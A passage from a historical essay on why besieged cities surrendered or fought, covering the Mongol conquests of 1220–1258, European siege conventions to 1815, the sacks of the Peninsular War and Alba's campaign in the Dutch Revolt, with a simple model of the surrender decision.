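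At Samarkand, which fell in the spring of 1220, safety depended partly on personal connections. The city fought for a couple of days, and its garrison sent elephants against the Mongols. Then the chief judge and the leading cleric went out to negotiate. More than 50,000 people under the two men's protection stayed at home while the Mongols drove everyone else out and looted the city. Afterwards the Mongols took 30,000 craftsmen and as many young men, and charged the rest 200,000 dinars for permission to go home.

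The Mongols gave the Turkish soldiers from the citadel Mongol haircuts, shaving the front of their heads as if to enrol them in the army, and killed them that night. Juvaini says the haircut was meant to calm them.

### Forced levies

The young men from Samarkand went into a forced levy, called a *hashar* in Persian. The Mongols raised one in most of the places they took and used it to attack the next. At Khojend, where the garrison had withdrawn to a fort in the middle of the Syr Darya, Juvaini counts 50,000 levies and 20,000 Mongols. The levies carried stones on foot from about 18 kilometres away, in groups of ten under Mongol officers, and mounted Mongols dropped the stones into the river. At Gurganj, the capital of Khwarazm, the besiegers filled the moat and then sent the levies forward to undermine the walls.

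The envoy at Zarnuq had not mentioned that the town's young men would be levied to serve outside Bukhara. The Mongols also kept raising levies after the first one, and they raised so many in Samarkand that Juvaini blames these levies for the ruin of the surrounding country.

The levies also lowered the next town's chance of holding out, because each surrender made the attacking force larger. Surrenders could therefore come faster even if nobody became more afraid of the Mongols.

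### Khorasan, 1221

Conditions were far worse the next year in Khorasan, which covered north-eastern Iran and parts of what are now Afghanistan and Turkmenistan. Balkh, one of its four great cities, had submitted to Jebe and Sübetei in 1220 and accepted a Mongol overseer. When Chinggis himself arrived, the city's leaders came out again with presents. He said he needed to take a census, ordered the whole population onto the plain, and had them killed.

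Juvaini explains that the Mongols could not trust anyone's submission while Jalal al-Din, the late sultan's son, was still fighting in the region. Balkh had no way to prove that it would stay loyal once they had moved on. Caesar had faced the same problem with the Aduatuci, who hid weapons when they surrendered. Chinggis destroyed Balkh even though it had surrendered, which made his own offer worthless, since other cities could now expect the same fate whether they surrendered or fought.

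Merv had also sent friendly messages in 1220. Then a former governor, Mujir al-Mulk, took over the city, and its forces captured about sixty Mongols, paraded them through the streets and killed them. Chinggis's son Tolui arrived in February 1221. He spent six days inspecting the walls and beat back a sortie on the seventh. Mujir al-Mulk then asked for mercy. Tolui reassured him, and Mujir al-Mulk came out with horses, camels and a list of the two hundred richest citizens. The inhabitants took four days to leave the city. Tolui's soldiers and levies then killed them all, except for four hundred craftsmen and some children.

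Nishapur's submission lasted a few months. After rumours spread that the sultan had won a victory further west, the men of nearby Tus killed their Mongol overseer and sent his head to Nishapur. In November an arrow from the city's walls killed Toghachar, Chinggis's son-in-law. When Tolui appeared in April with a much larger army, the chief judge went out to offer tribute, but Tolui refused it. His troops broke in within days. Toghachar's widow rode in afterwards with an escort to finish the killing.

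In the table, † marks cities that surrendered but suffered a massacre anyway, and ‡ marks cities that the Mongols destroyed for rebelling after submitting.

| City | Date | What the city did | What the Mongols did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nur | 1220 | Submitted before an assault | Looted the houses by agreement and killed nobody |
| Bukhara | 1220 | Citizens opened the gates, garrison fought on | Spared most citizens, burned most of the town, killed the garrison |
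| Samarkand | 1220 | Surrendered after a short fight, citadel held out | Spared most citizens, took craftsmen and levies, killed the Turkish troops |
| Gurganj | 1221 | Fought street by street | Deported craftsmen, enslaved young women and children, killed the other men |
| Balkh † | 1221 | Submitted twice | Killed the population |
| Merv † | 1221 | Surrendered after a week on a promise of safety | Killed nearly everyone |
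| Nishapur ‡ | 1221 | Submitted, then rebelled | Killed nearly everyone and levelled the city |
| Bamiyan | 1221 | Fought | Killed every living thing |
| Ghazna † | 1221–22 | Submitted voluntarily | Took the craftsmen and killed the rest |
| Herat ‡ | 1221–22 | Surrendered, then rebelled | Spared most people the first time, killed them the second |

The entry for Herat follows the usual modern reconstruction. Juvaini devotes one line to the city. According to a note in the English translation of his history, another Persian historian, Juzjani, described an eight-month siege and a general massacre.

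The label "bad city" comes from Bamiyan, where a bolt from the walls killed Chinggis's favourite grandson. Chinggis ordered his men to take no prisoners and spare no animals, and he named the place Ma'u-Baligh, "Bad Town". Gießauf treats the phrase as the Mongols' general label for any town that showed no intention of surrendering. It may have become one later, but Juvaini uses it for Bamiyan alone. As an example of what happened to such towns, Gießauf cites Juvaini's account of the massacre at Balkh, but Balkh's leaders had come out with presents.

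### Baghdad, 1258

A generation later, Möngke sent his brother Hülegü to complete the conquest of the Middle East. The Lieber Institute quotes Möngke's instructions to treat those who submitted with kindness and humiliate those who resisted. Baghdad was ruled by the caliph al-Musta'sim, the religious figurehead of most Sunni Muslims. He had once made a gesture of submission, but he sent no troops when Hülegü demanded them. Hülegü threatened to leave nobody in the caliph's realm alive. Al-Musta'sim answered that every God-fearing person from east to west was his soldier.

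Very few of them came. In January 1258 the Mongols broke the dykes behind the caliph's army at night and destroyed the army the next day. During the siege they shot messages into Baghdad on arrows, promising safety to Christians, Jews, Shi'ites, merchants, scholars and anyone else who did not fight. The Mongols took the walls in early February and stayed on them, avoiding the kind of street fighting in which they had lost so many men at Gurganj.

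The caliph came out of Baghdad on 10 February. Hülegü asked him to tell his people to put down their weapons, and the Mongols killed the soldiers who obeyed. They sacked the city for about a week and executed the caliph soon afterwards. The Mongols kept their promises to civilians better. Christians were left almost unharmed, as were many Shi'ites and the merchants who paid. One Shi'ite scholar left with a thousand relatives and friends under a safe conduct. Hülegü appointed the caliph's vizier as governor and assigned three thousand horsemen to bury the dead and reopen the markets.

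In *Violence and Non-Violence in the Mongol Conquest of Baghdad (1258)* (2018), the historian Michal Biran disputes the still common view that Islamic civilisation never recovered from the fall of Baghdad. Biran accepts that the conquest was violent, but argues from medieval biographies that the Mongols did not aim the violence at Islamic civilisation as a whole. They also used non-violent means, and the city recovered quickly. On this account, the recovery helped Muslims further east to accept the conquest and dwell little on its violence, until modern nationalists revived the memory. One of Biran's main witnesses is Safi al-Din Urmawi, a famous musician who lived through the siege and left a very unusual account of it.

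The argument seems right about the city as a whole. But medieval biographers wrote mostly about scholars, officials and artists, who were the most likely to have a protector or belong to a group named on the arrows. Their biographies may not reflect how porters or foot soldiers experienced 1258.

### Did terror make cities surrender?

The Mongols are often said to have destroyed one city so that the next would surrender. Gießauf holds that they meant their massacres as warnings, and cites Thomas of Spalato, a Dalmatian churchman who reported that they rode along the Danube in the winter of 1241–42 with children's bodies on their lances. They almost certainly wanted to frighten people, but the sources make it hard to tell whether the fear produced surrenders.

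Juvaini came from a family of officials. His grandfather had served the sultan, and his father went over to the Mongols in the 1230s. Juvaini began his history at the Mongol capital and later governed Baghdad for Hülegü. He had good reason to blame the destroyed cities for their fate, and he often calls the people who resisted ruffians. It would have suited him to write that the Mongols destroyed only towns that resisted, so his reports of massacres at Balkh and Ghazna after they had submitted are probably true.

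Juvaini's numbers are less reliable. He says that a nobleman and some helpers spent thirteen days and nights counting the dead at Merv and reached more than 1.3 million. Between them they would have had to count more than one body a second without stopping. He gives the figure of 30,000 for the dead garrison at Bukhara, and again at Samarkand for each of the dead garrison, the craftsmen and the levy. He did not record the total he had heard for Gurganj because he did not believe it.

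Both conquerors and survivors exaggerated death tolls. For Baghdad, one chronicler wrote vaguely of tens of thousands of dead, while Hülegü boasted of more than 200,000 in a letter of 1262. By the end of the fifteenth century, the reported total had passed two million, though the city had probably never held more than half a million people.

An exaggerated rumour can frighten a town as much as a true one, so false figures do not by themselves refute the claim about terror. But historians have the numbers people wrote down decades later, and very little of what a townsman in 1220 had heard. Juvaini preserves one such report, from a man who had escaped from Bukhara and told people in Khorasan, "They came, they sapped, they burnt, they slew, they plundered and they departed." He did not mention that most of the citizens had opened their gates and lived, which would have helped the Mongols.

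The best evidence for the effect of terror comes from the lower Syr Darya, early in the war. At Suqnaq a crowd killed the Mongols' envoy, a Muslim merchant with relatives in the town. Chinggis's eldest son Jochi took the town in seven days and killed nearly everyone. Of the next three towns, two put up little resistance and one fought hard. Then another envoy, Chin-Temür, faced an angry crowd at Jand. He reminded them of Suqnaq and promised to keep the army away, and they let him go unharmed. The army had not planned to attack Jand, but it did so after he reported that the town was weak and divided. The people shut their gates but hardly fought, and their only catapult broke. The Mongols looted the town for nine days and killed a few men who had been rude to Chin-Temür.

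Fear clearly worked at Jand, although the Mongols broke their promise to the town. It may also have worked at Nishapur in 1220. Shortly before, the people of Zava had refused to give the Mongols food, then beaten drums and jeered as they rode away. The Mongols turned back, stormed the town and killed everyone they saw. Juvaini says the news terrified all of Khorasan.

Other surrenders came too early for this explanation to apply. On the usual dating, Zarnuq and Nur surrendered while Otrar was still holding out, before the Mongols had destroyed any of the sultan's great cities. The army outside and the sultan's absence persuaded them. Many of the towns that submitted to Jebe and Sübetei in 1220 did so while the sultan was fleeing from these two generals, which left the towns no hope of relief. Once the Mongols had passed, people began strengthening their forts again.

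After the massacre at Balkh, Chinggis met resistance at Talaqan, Gurzivan and Bamiyan in turn. The first section's arithmetic predicts this when defenders stop believing the terms, but these were strongholds in difficult terrain and might have fought anyway. Merv is evidence against a loss of trust, because it asked for terms soon after Balkh, though the promise it received was false.

Merv is also the strongest evidence against the idea that terror kept people obedient. In November 1221, less than a year after the massacre, survivors and newcomers in the city saw their Mongol overseer moving some craftsmen out. They concluded that he had received bad news and was about to flee, so they revolted. The Mongols came back and killed them, but more people moved in, and they rebelled too. Farther away, the defenders of Diaoyucheng in China in 1259 and the Mamluks of Egypt in 1260 also refused to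 surrender, even though they could know what the Mongols did to those who refused.

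## European siege conventions, 1300–1815

By around 1700, European armies shared a customary scale of surrender terms, which got worse for the defenders as a siege went on. A fortress governor in the Low Countries could therefore predict fairly well what would happen to his soldiers and the townspeople if he surrendered early, late or not at all. When Merv surrendered to Tolui in 1221, its people had only his word for how they would be treated.

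The customs had medieval roots. *Surrender in Medieval Europe* (Gillingham, 2012) describes an early period in which armies routinely killed the men and enslaved the women and children, so warriors very rarely surrendered. As slavery died out, captured knights became worth ransoming, and surrender became a sensible and even honourable choice for them. Townspeople who refused terms and forced an attacker to storm their walls gained much less from the change. According to *Siege conventions in Western Europe and the Latin East* (de Souza and France, 2008), soldiers already followed unwritten rules in the twelfth century, and the laws of war became systematic from the thirteenth.

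### The ladder of terms

*Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century* (Daly 2022) describes how a regular siege worked after gunpowder had made high, thin castle walls useless. The attackers surrounded the town and dug a trench parallel to its walls. They then dug forward in zigzags, so that the defenders could not fire along the trenches, and brought up their guns. They aimed to make a "practicable" breach, a gap in the wall wide enough for an assault party to get through.

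The besieging commander sent a summons to surrender before starting the siege works, and the governor nearly always refused it. The commander made further offers as the trenches advanced. A governor who wanted to negotiate had his drummers beat a signal called the chamade and raised a white flag. The two sides then signed a list of articles covering the soldiers, the inhabitants and the handover of the town.

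| When the town gave in | Garrison | Inhabitants and their property | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the summons | Could hope for the best terms: to march out armed and fight again later | Safe under the signed articles | The besieging commander, though the governor's own ruler might punish him |
| After the batteries opened | Worse terms as time passed, down to surrendering their arms and becoming prisoners | Safe under the articles, if bombardment had spared them | The besieging commander |
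| At a practicable breach | Honours or captivity, depending on the bargain | Safe under the articles | The besieging commander, and the governor's ruler usually accepted it |
| Captured by storm | The attackers could lawfully kill them | Open to plunder, and often to murder and rape | Nobody reliably |

No court enforced the signed articles of surrender. Commanders kept them mainly to protect their reputations and because their own garrisons in other towns might need the same treatment the next year.

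How long a town could resist before losing its claim to mercy depended on its strength. The seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius cited the Roman custom of sparing towns that surrendered before the ram touched the wall. He said that armies still followed the principle, so that a weak town had to yield before the batteries opened fire and a strong one before the assault. This makes some sense as a rule against waste, since a weak town that forced an army to bring up its heavy guns used up time and lives on both sides with little chance of holding out.

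As late as 1801, a written summons could still resemble those of Chinggis Khan's time. In May of that year, the Spanish commander Manuel Godoy demanded that Campo Maior, in Portugal, surrender or face assault, sack and the death of its inhabitants of both sexes, according to the website of the British Cemetery Elvas.

### The governor's two dangers

The enemy might kill a governor for holding out too long, and his own king might execute him for surrendering too soon. After the Austrians took the fortress of Glatz by surprise in 1760, Frederick the Great of Prussia had its commander tried and executed. Such executions were rare, but an inquiry could be punishing in itself. The Spanish general José Imaz surrendered Badajoz to the French in March 1811. Spanish guerrillas rescued him on the way to France, but his own government arrested him when he reached Cádiz, and his court martial did not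 clear him until 1813.

Rulers had a reason to be harsh with governors who surrendered. A fortress was useful largely because it delayed an invading army. Each extra week of resistance helped the king, who was elsewhere, but put the governor's own life at risk. The king could not see how much powder was left or how the soldiers were behaving, so he could not easily tell whether a governor had surrendered because his position was hopeless or because he was afraid.

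A breach was hard to fake, which made it a useful sign that a governor could surrender. Custom held that he had done his duty once the enemy had made a practicable breach, or once food or ammunition had run out, provided that no relief was coming. A breach therefore excused the governor for surrendering, even as it gave the attackers a right to be merciless. Louis XIV of France reportedly told an officer who had defended Béthune too zealously in 1710 that playing the hero at the wrong time made a man a laughing stock.

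Somebody still had to judge whether a breach was practicable. At Bergen-op-Zoom in 1747 the Dutch decided theirs was not. The French stormed it by surprise and sacked the town, killing an estimated 2,000 civilians.

### Respite agreements

A medieval commander could also surrender a castle without disgrace by promising to hand it over on a fixed date unless his own side relieved it first. Both sides then stopped fighting, the garrison usually gave hostages, and the commander sent word to his king. If no army had appeared by that date, he opened the gates on the agreed terms. The king could hardly blame him after being warned and failing to relieve the castle.

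The agreement removes *t*, the value of losing after a fight, from the first section's inequality. Suppose freedom is worth 100 to the defenders, trusted terms are worth 54, and relief has a 0.3 chance of arriving. Surrendering at once is worth 54. Fighting to the end, with death for the losers, is worth 30. A respite is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 54, or about 68, because the garrison stays free if relief arrives and still gets its terms if it doesn't.

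The besieger makes a concession by letting the garrison wait without penalty. In return, he gets an end date, so the defenders can wait only once, and he avoids an assault. His main risk is that the relieving army will arrive and defeat him.

In an ordinary siege, each side nearly always had to guess whether help was coming, and the two sides argued about it, as the Melians and Athenians did for much of their dialogue. A respite let both sides see whether help arrived.

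A conditional surrender agreement at Stirling Castle led to a battle. In 1313 the castle was one of the last English strongholds in Scotland, and Edward Bruce, brother of the Scottish king Robert, was besieging it. Its commander, Sir Philip Mowbray, agreed to surrender if no English army had relieved him by midsummer day 1314. John Barbour, a Scottish poet writing some sixty years later, says Mowbray had a full year, but many historians now think the two men made the agreement in the spring of 1314. In Barbour's account, Robert was appalled. He had spent years avoiding pitched battles with the English, and his brother's agreement gave their richer king a date and place for one.

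Edward II of England arrived with a large army on 23 June, the day before the deadline. According to the chronicler Sir Thomas Gray, Mowbray rode out and told him he need come no closer, because the army was already near enough for the castle to count as relieved. The English fought anyway, and the Scots routed them over two days at Bannockburn. Edward fled to the castle, but Mowbray turned him away because he now had to surrender it along with anyone inside. Mowbray then handed over the castle as agreed, and Robert had it pulled down.

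The agreement spared the garrison an assault but helped bring about one of the largest battles of the age. Robert had wanted neither a battle nor a massacre in a town, but the battle was the better outcome because most of the dead were soldiers.

Gray's story also shows how much depended on the definition of relief. At Berwick in 1333, a few Scots fought their way into the town on the last day, and the defenders declared it relieved. Edward III disagreed and hanged a hostage, the son of the town's commander, in front of the walls. The next agreement defined relief as the Scots winning a battle on Scottish soil, forcing a crossing of the Tweed at a particular stretch, or getting 200 men-at-arms into the town. The Scots chose to fight a battle and lost it at Halidon Hill.

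Henry V of England besieged Harfleur, on the coast of Normandy, in August 1415. A chaplain in his army wrote that Henry first offered the town peace, as Deuteronomy 20 requires. The town refused. By mid-September Henry's guns had wrecked much of the defences, but dysentery was ruining his army. As he prepared a general assault, the defenders promised to surrender on 22 September unless the French king or his eldest son, the dauphin, rescued them. They asked the dauphin for help, but he answered that his forces were not ready, and the town surrendered on the agreed date.

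Henry took the town without the assault he threatens in Shakespeare's play. The inhabitants kept their lives, but he held the richer ones for ransom, expelled some 2,000 poor people, mostly women and children, and invited English settlers to take over the houses. Waiting four more days had done him very little harm, and it let the garrison's leaders show that France had abandoned them.

### Why storms became rare

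Armies of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries sacked many towns that had refused to surrender. The worst case was the Protestant city of Magdeburg in 1631, where about 20,000 people died after the Holy Roman Emperor's troops stormed the walls. Oliver Cromwell's army killed about 3,500 soldiers and civilians at Drogheda, in Ireland, in 1649.

After that, the massacres became much less common in western Europe, though sieges did not. The War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14) included at least 115 sieges in Europe. The Duke of Marlborough, the leading British general, conducted 26 in the Low Countries, and every one ended in a negotiated surrender. Officers across Europe learned siege methods from Vauban, Louis XIV's chief engineer, who allowed 41 days for a typical siege and urged commanders to use more gunpowder and shed less blood.

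Better guns explain part of the change. Once an attacker could bring enough artillery close to a breach, both sides could see that the defenders' chance of holding out, *h*, had collapsed, while the penalty for fighting on was still severe. Armies were also better paid and disciplined than during the wars of religion, and military writers had begun to treat humane conduct as part of an officer's profession.

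It is hard to tell whether towns escaped sack because their governors feared it and surrendered in time, or because attackers disliked it. If every governor surrenders at the breach, there will be no sacks, even if the attackers were willing to carry them out. Marlborough's 26 sieges are therefore weaker evidence of his mercy than they seem. Barcelona is better evidence of restraint. In September 1714 the Duke of Berwick's troops, fighting for the Bourbon king Philip V, stormed the city after weeks of refusals and were already fighting inside it when its authorities asked for terms. Berwick remarked that he could now put everyone to the sword, then promised the inhabitants their lives and property, and his army kept the promise.

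Berwick had razed the Spanish town of Xàtiva in 1707, saying he wanted to spread terror and discourage similar obstinacy. Barcelona still held out stubbornly seven years later, so razing Xàtiva had limited effect there.

In 1732 the French engraver Jacques Rigaud published six prints of a siege, inspired by the siege of Barcelona. The last shows soldiers plundering the town. This had not happened at Barcelona, and Rigaud admits in the caption that it very seldom happened anywhere. In 1769 the British military lawyer Stephen Payne Adye wrote that armies no longer gave captured towns up to plunder.

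Sieges remained violent despite these conventions. The besiegers who took Lille in 1708 suffered some 12,000 dead and wounded. Attackers also continued to use civilians as leverage. Marlborough told a deputation from Ghent that the citizens must help him against their garrison or expect the worst, and at Tournai in 1745 the French general Maurice de Saxe drove refugees back into the fortress to eat its food. Further east, the older violence continued. In 1737, at Ochakov on the Black Sea, Russian troops massacred much of an Ottoman garrison that had already surrendered.

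### Napoleon's governors fight on

The sacking of towns returned to western Europe in the Peninsular War of 1808–14, in which Britain, Portugal and Spain fought Napoleon's armies. Most of the war's roughly thirty regular sieges still ended in capitulation. In every siege that ended in a sack, the garrison had refused to surrender after the besiegers made a practicable breach in the walls.

The French did this to Spanish towns first. At Lérida in 1810, General Suchet's men stormed the walls, drove the inhabitants into the citadel and shelled it until the garrison surrendered. The following year they stormed Tarragona and slaughtered much of its garrison. Suchet had the wounded Spanish governor, Contreras, carried before him on a stretcher and told him he had caused these horrors by resisting longer than the laws of war allowed. By his own account, Contreras answered that no law forbade him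 to repel an assault if he thought he could, and that people would have called him a coward if he had not tried.

Napoleon agreed with Contreras, at least about French fortresses. His general order required their garrisons to endure at least one assault before yielding, according to The Past's *Ciudad Rodrigo and Badajoz*, so a governor could no longer justify surrender to him by pointing to a breach in the walls. Daly (2022), in *Surrender*, gives two further reasons why Napoleon's governors obeyed. Lazare Carnot, an engineer and former war minister, wrote a treatise teaching officers how to defend a breach. Ideas of military honour had also been shifting for decades towards what Daly calls a cult of obstinacy.

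A breach could also be held more often than Vauban's age supposed. General Philippon, who commanded at Badajoz, reminded his men that a soldier climbing a ladder cannot use his weapon, and that a careful defender can kill one after another as their heads appear. (He didn't mention how the rest would feel when they reached the top.)

### Ciudad Rodrigo, Badajoz and San Sebastián

The Duke of Wellington's army stormed Ciudad Rodrigo in January 1812. Its soldiers plundered the town for a night but killed few civilians, if any. The sack of Badajoz that April was far worse. The British and Portuguese lost 3,713 men in the assault alone, according to Daly's *Storm and Sack*. A British officer, Dugald MacGibbon, wrote to his father the next day that he did not believe anyone had killed a single Frenchman in cold blood, and that the soldiers' whole anger seemed to fall on the Spaniards. The sack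 of San Sebastián, in August 1813, went on for days, and the town burned down during it.

Custom allowed the British to kill the French soldiers, but they mostly spared them and attacked the Spaniards, who were their allies. *Garrisons* (2022), another chapter of Daly's book, attributes this mercy to a code of honour that British and French soldiers shared. British troops killed Indian defenders at Seringapatam and Gawilghur, and Spanish defenders at Montevideo in South America, who had resisted in the same way. Even within one garrison, the code did not protect everyone. According to several memoirs, some Tuscans serving with the French at Ciudad Rodrigo threw down their arms and called out that they were poor Italians, but the British still shot at them.

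Some soldiers justified their treatment of the Spaniards by saying that the inhabitants had been unfriendly or had sided with the French. A simpler explanation is that the townspeople were at home with wine and silver to loot, while the French were prisoners under guard.

Wellington later regretted sparing the garrison of Ciudad Rodrigo. In a letter of 1820 he argued that garrisons in the previous century had surrendered at the breach because they knew they had no claim to quarter after a storm. He thought that killing the garrison would probably have saved 5,000 men at Badajoz. His reasoning matches the first section's figures for a garrison that expects quarter, but his number is too high, since he lost roughly 5,000 men in the whole siege, including the weeks before the assault. Philippon also had Napoleon's orders to consider, and the French could have taken revenge on their British prisoners.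 Still, when Philippon chose to fight, he knew that most of the garrison at Ciudad Rodrigo had fought and survived.

### Policy or loss of control?

If the British meant the sacks as a warning, it was a poor one, because a French governor had little reason to surrender for the sake of Spanish families.

Yet the army did not treat plunder as mutiny. Late on the day after the storming of Badajoz, at least fifteen hours into the sack, Wellington issued an order that began "It is now full time that the plunder of Badajoz should cease". One officer recalled that the men had permission to enjoy themselves for the rest of the day. The men saw plunder as their customary reward for the assault, and Wellington's wording suggests that he did too.

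Daly (2022), in *On Wellington's Watch*, argues that Wellington thought a sack was almost impossible to prevent, so he tried to contain it. He had little power over his troops once they were past the breach, in the dark, with many of their officers dead. He tried harder as the war went on, sending in military police and, at Badajoz, putting up a gallows in the cathedral square. The Lieber Institute notes that the British articles of war outlawed plunder in general but did not mention stormed towns. After San Sebastián, General Thomas Graham told Wellington that it would take a different military code to stop men being disorderly on such an occasion.

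Commanders seem to have allowed the plunder, then failed to stop the murders and rapes. Most officers who wrote about the killings were horrified by them. But commanders who let thousands of armed, exhausted men loose in a town full of drink would have had a fair idea that violence would follow.

Commanders also used the uncertainty, since a general who said he could not control his army could threaten a massacre without having to order one or take the blame. At Tarragona, Suchet claimed a legal right to kill and burn. A few months later, he warned the Spanish commander at Valencia that he would not be able to restrain his soldiers after an assault, and that the commander alone would answer for it before God. Valencia surrendered.

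Historians disagree about how much these sacks differed from earlier ones. Bruce Collins sees no essential difference from those before the 1790s, while Fergus Robson thinks that French siege violence during the Revolution exceeded earlier levels. Daly stresses that sacks remained rare outside Spain and now caused much shame.

### The legal end of sack

Graham's different code came fifty years later, when the Union army adopted the Lieber Code in 1863 during the American Civil War. Article 44 banned pillage and sacking "even after taking a place by main force", with penalties up to death. The Hague Convention of 1899 put a similar rule into a treaty. Its Article 28 prohibits pillaging a town, even one taken by assault, and Article 23 forbids killing enemies who have surrendered or declaring that no quarter will be given.

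That last rule covers the threat as well as the act. Suvorov's note to Izmail threatened death if his troops had to storm the walls, so it would have been an offence under the rule even if the commander had surrendered the same day.

Armies have broken all these rules since, but a besieger who obeys them must now treat people who surrender late, or who are defeated in an assault, much as he treats those who surrendered at the first summons. In the first section's example, defenders then do better by resisting if their chance of holding out is above 0.23, down from 0.54. Because the law protects prisoners, it may make defenders more willing to believe the besieger's terms, but it also removes most of their reason to surrender early.

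Under the Hague rules, a besieging commander could still use the siege itself to make each day worse than the last for the people inside. The rules did not mention starvation, and they let him bombard a defended town as long as he tried to warn the authorities first.

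## The Dutch revolt and other refusals to surrender

In 1572 the Duke of Alba, who governed the Netherlands for Philip II of Spain, set out to recapture towns that had rebelled against Philip. European siege customs protected lawful enemies, and Alba did not consider the rebels lawful enemies. Fagel (2021), in *Protagonists of War*, explains that the Spaniards had two grounds for severity. The laws of war left defenders at the besiegers' mercy if they had not surrendered before the guns were in place, and rebels against a lawful ruler could expect worse treatment than other enemies.

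The revolt had begun on 1 April, when a few hundred exiles who lived by piracy seized the small port of Brielle in the name of William, Prince of Orange. Dozens of towns then let the rebels in. Most of the inhabitants were Catholic, like Alba. But they had spent years housing and feeding more than 10,000 foreign soldiers through floods and bad harvests, and Alba was now trying to impose new taxes on everyone (Claramunt Soto, 2023, *Es necesario castigo* ["Punishment is necessary"]).

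Orange had counted on help from French Protestants, but that hope ended in August, when Catholics killed thousands of them in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. In September he failed to relieve Mons, near the French border, and the town surrendered on the 19th. Alba gave it terms, and Julián Romero, one of his best officers, helped to organise the free departure of the rebel commander and his men. Romero assured the commander that the Spaniards would respect the treaty.

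### Mechelen, Zutphen and Naarden

Alba treated the next town, Mechelen, very differently. It had let in some of Orange's troops, and his army reached it at the beginning of October. According to the historian Geoffrey Parker, in *Why Did the Dutch Revolt Last Eighty Years?*, Mechelen surrendered unconditionally, but Alba let his soldiers sack it anyway, expecting that the other rebel towns in the south would then make their peace. They did so, and after he treated Zutphen the same way in November, all the rebel strongholds in the north-east gave in. In a letter quoted on the military history website Weapons and Warfare, Alba told the king that he had conquered two provinces "with the capture of Zutphen and the terror that it caused". The rebel towns of Friesland surrendered too, and he pardoned them.

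Up to this point the policy worked much as Alba intended. He had promised Mechelen nothing, so he had not broken his word there, and the towns that surrendered afterwards could see that he sometimes granted pardons.

Naarden was a small town just inside the province of Holland, with a weak garrison and poor walls. At the start of December the Spaniards killed almost all its men and burned it. Historians disagree about whether they had first promised to spare it. Lambertus Hortensius, a schoolmaster who was one of the town's negotiators, wrote that Romero answered unclearly at first but eventually promised to spare all lives and goods and shook hands on it three times, though nobody asked him to put it in writing. Romero's soldiers entered the town, called the male inhabitants to the town hall and killed them there.

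Alba told the king that there had been no surrender, and that the infantry had got over the walls and "cut the throats of burghers and soldiers without letting anybody escape". Maximilien Morillon, a senior churchman who was loyal to the king but detested his soldiers, gave a third account about a week after the massacre. He wrote that the townspeople had taken their keys to Alba's son, Don Fadrique, who commanded the army. In his account, Don Fadrique would not accept their excuses, and his troops entered unopposed the next morning.

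Fagel thinks Morillon may be the most reliable of the three for now. The negotiators had good reason to blame Romero's treachery for a disaster that others might have blamed on them, and it is hard to see why Romero would have promised so much to a town with nothing to bargain with. If Morillon was right, Naarden handed over its keys without a promise in return. But the towns further on were unlikely to distinguish this from a broken promise, and Morillon already thought the massacre had made them less willing to surrender.

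Even so, terror nearly worked in Holland as well. Parker notes that three magistrates from Haarlem came to offer their town's surrender on 3 December, just after the killing. The Spanish commander insisted that they surrender unconditionally, and Haarlem refused. Other towns were also willing to negotiate, but not to surrender without terms.

The first section's arithmetic shows how the same massacres could lead some towns to surrender and others to fight. Suppose again that freedom is worth 100, life under kept terms 60, and capture after a fight 0. If people see only a 0.3 chance that the Spaniards will keep their terms, surrender is worth 18. A town in Brabant with old walls and no help coming might have a 0.05 chance of holding out. Fighting is then worth 5, so the town surrenders. A town in Holland, with water around it and a friendly fleet nearby, might have a 0.3 chance, which makes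 fighting worth 30, so it fights. If both towns had put the chance of the Spaniards keeping their terms at 0.9, surrender would have been worth 54 and both would have opened their gates.

This fits Claramunt Soto's judgement that calculated brutality made places without adequate defences surrender quickly, drove others to resist with determination, and harmed Spain politically. On these figures, Alba's reputation lost him only the towns that had some chance of holding out, and those towns would also be expensive to besiege.

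### Seven months at Haarlem

The siege of Haarlem began on 11 December, in freezing weather. Alba's army had shrunk with each town it recovered because he had to leave a garrison there, whereas the Mongols had gained levies from the towns they took. Weapons and Warfare puts Alba's remaining strength at barely 12,000 men.

An early assault on a small breach failed, and Romero lost an eye. By May he was writing to Alba almost admiringly about the defenders. They sent messages by pigeon and vaulted over canals on long poles, each with a small plate near the tip to keep it from sinking into the mud. They also rebuilt their walls so fast that he advised bombarding at dawn and storming the same day, because "in one night they would make it even stronger than before".

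Haarlem was counting on Orange for relief. He had been getting food into the town across a nearby lake until the Spaniards won control of the water in the spring. In July he sent an army of about 5,000. The Spaniards destroyed it outside the town, and a captain who was there reported 1,400 bodies on the field. Haarlem surrendered a few days later, on 12 July 1573.

Parker writes that the citizens surrendered on condition that the Spaniards spare their lives, but that Alba executed about twenty of them, along with most of the garrison. The executioners began with swords and later tied men up and threw them into the river Spaarne. They let the English and Germans go but killed the Scots, Walloons, Flemings and Brabanters. A Dutch historian later counted 900 executions and a Spanish chronicler 3,000, while Alba reported 2,300.

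So most of the citizens got what the Spaniards had promised them. They also paid 240,000 guilders so that the soldiers would not plunder the town. But the soldiers had gone without pay for a long time and had been looking forward to the plunder, so they mutinied. Romero had to climb through a breach in the wall to escape them. A commander who cannot pay his army will struggle to keep any promise to protect a town's property, and Alba was short of money throughout the war.

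John Lothrop Motley, in *The Rise of the Dutch Republic* (1855), tells of some mutineers who disguised themselves as merchants, visited Orange in his bedroom, and offered to sell him Haarlem for 40,000 guilders. Orange could not raise the money in time. Alba took most of August to end the mutiny and had to pay each soldier thirty crowns.

### Alkmaar refuses

On 26 July Alba issued a proclamation in the king's name to the towns still in revolt. It promised to forgive and forget every sin if they returned in time, and compared the king to a hen gathering her chicks. If they refused, the king would starve them, lay the country waste, and repopulate it with strangers. Motley wrote that the proclamation had no effect. He was a passionate admirer of the Dutch, but Parker also found that after Haarlem no other town in Holland negotiated a settlement.

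Alba took this as proof that he had been too kind. In a letter that Motley quotes, he told Philip that he meant to kill everyone in Alkmaar once he had captured it. The example of Haarlem had been no use, he wrote, so perhaps an example of cruelty would bring the other towns to their senses. But people in Holland already expected death if they fought and lost, so a worse massacre could hardly add to their fear and could only reduce their trust in him.

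Don Fadrique surrounded Alkmaar, a small town in the north of Holland, on 21 August. The town had about 800 soldiers and 1,300 armed citizens. Estimates of the besieging army range from 6,500, the figure given by a captured Spaniard, to 16,000. On 18 September the Spaniards attacked for several hours while the defenders poured boiling water, pitch and molten lead on them and threw burning hoops around their necks. Older Dutch histories claim a thousand Spanish dead, but modern historians think two hundred is more likely. The next day the Spanish soldiers refused to attack again, even when their officers stabbed some of them.

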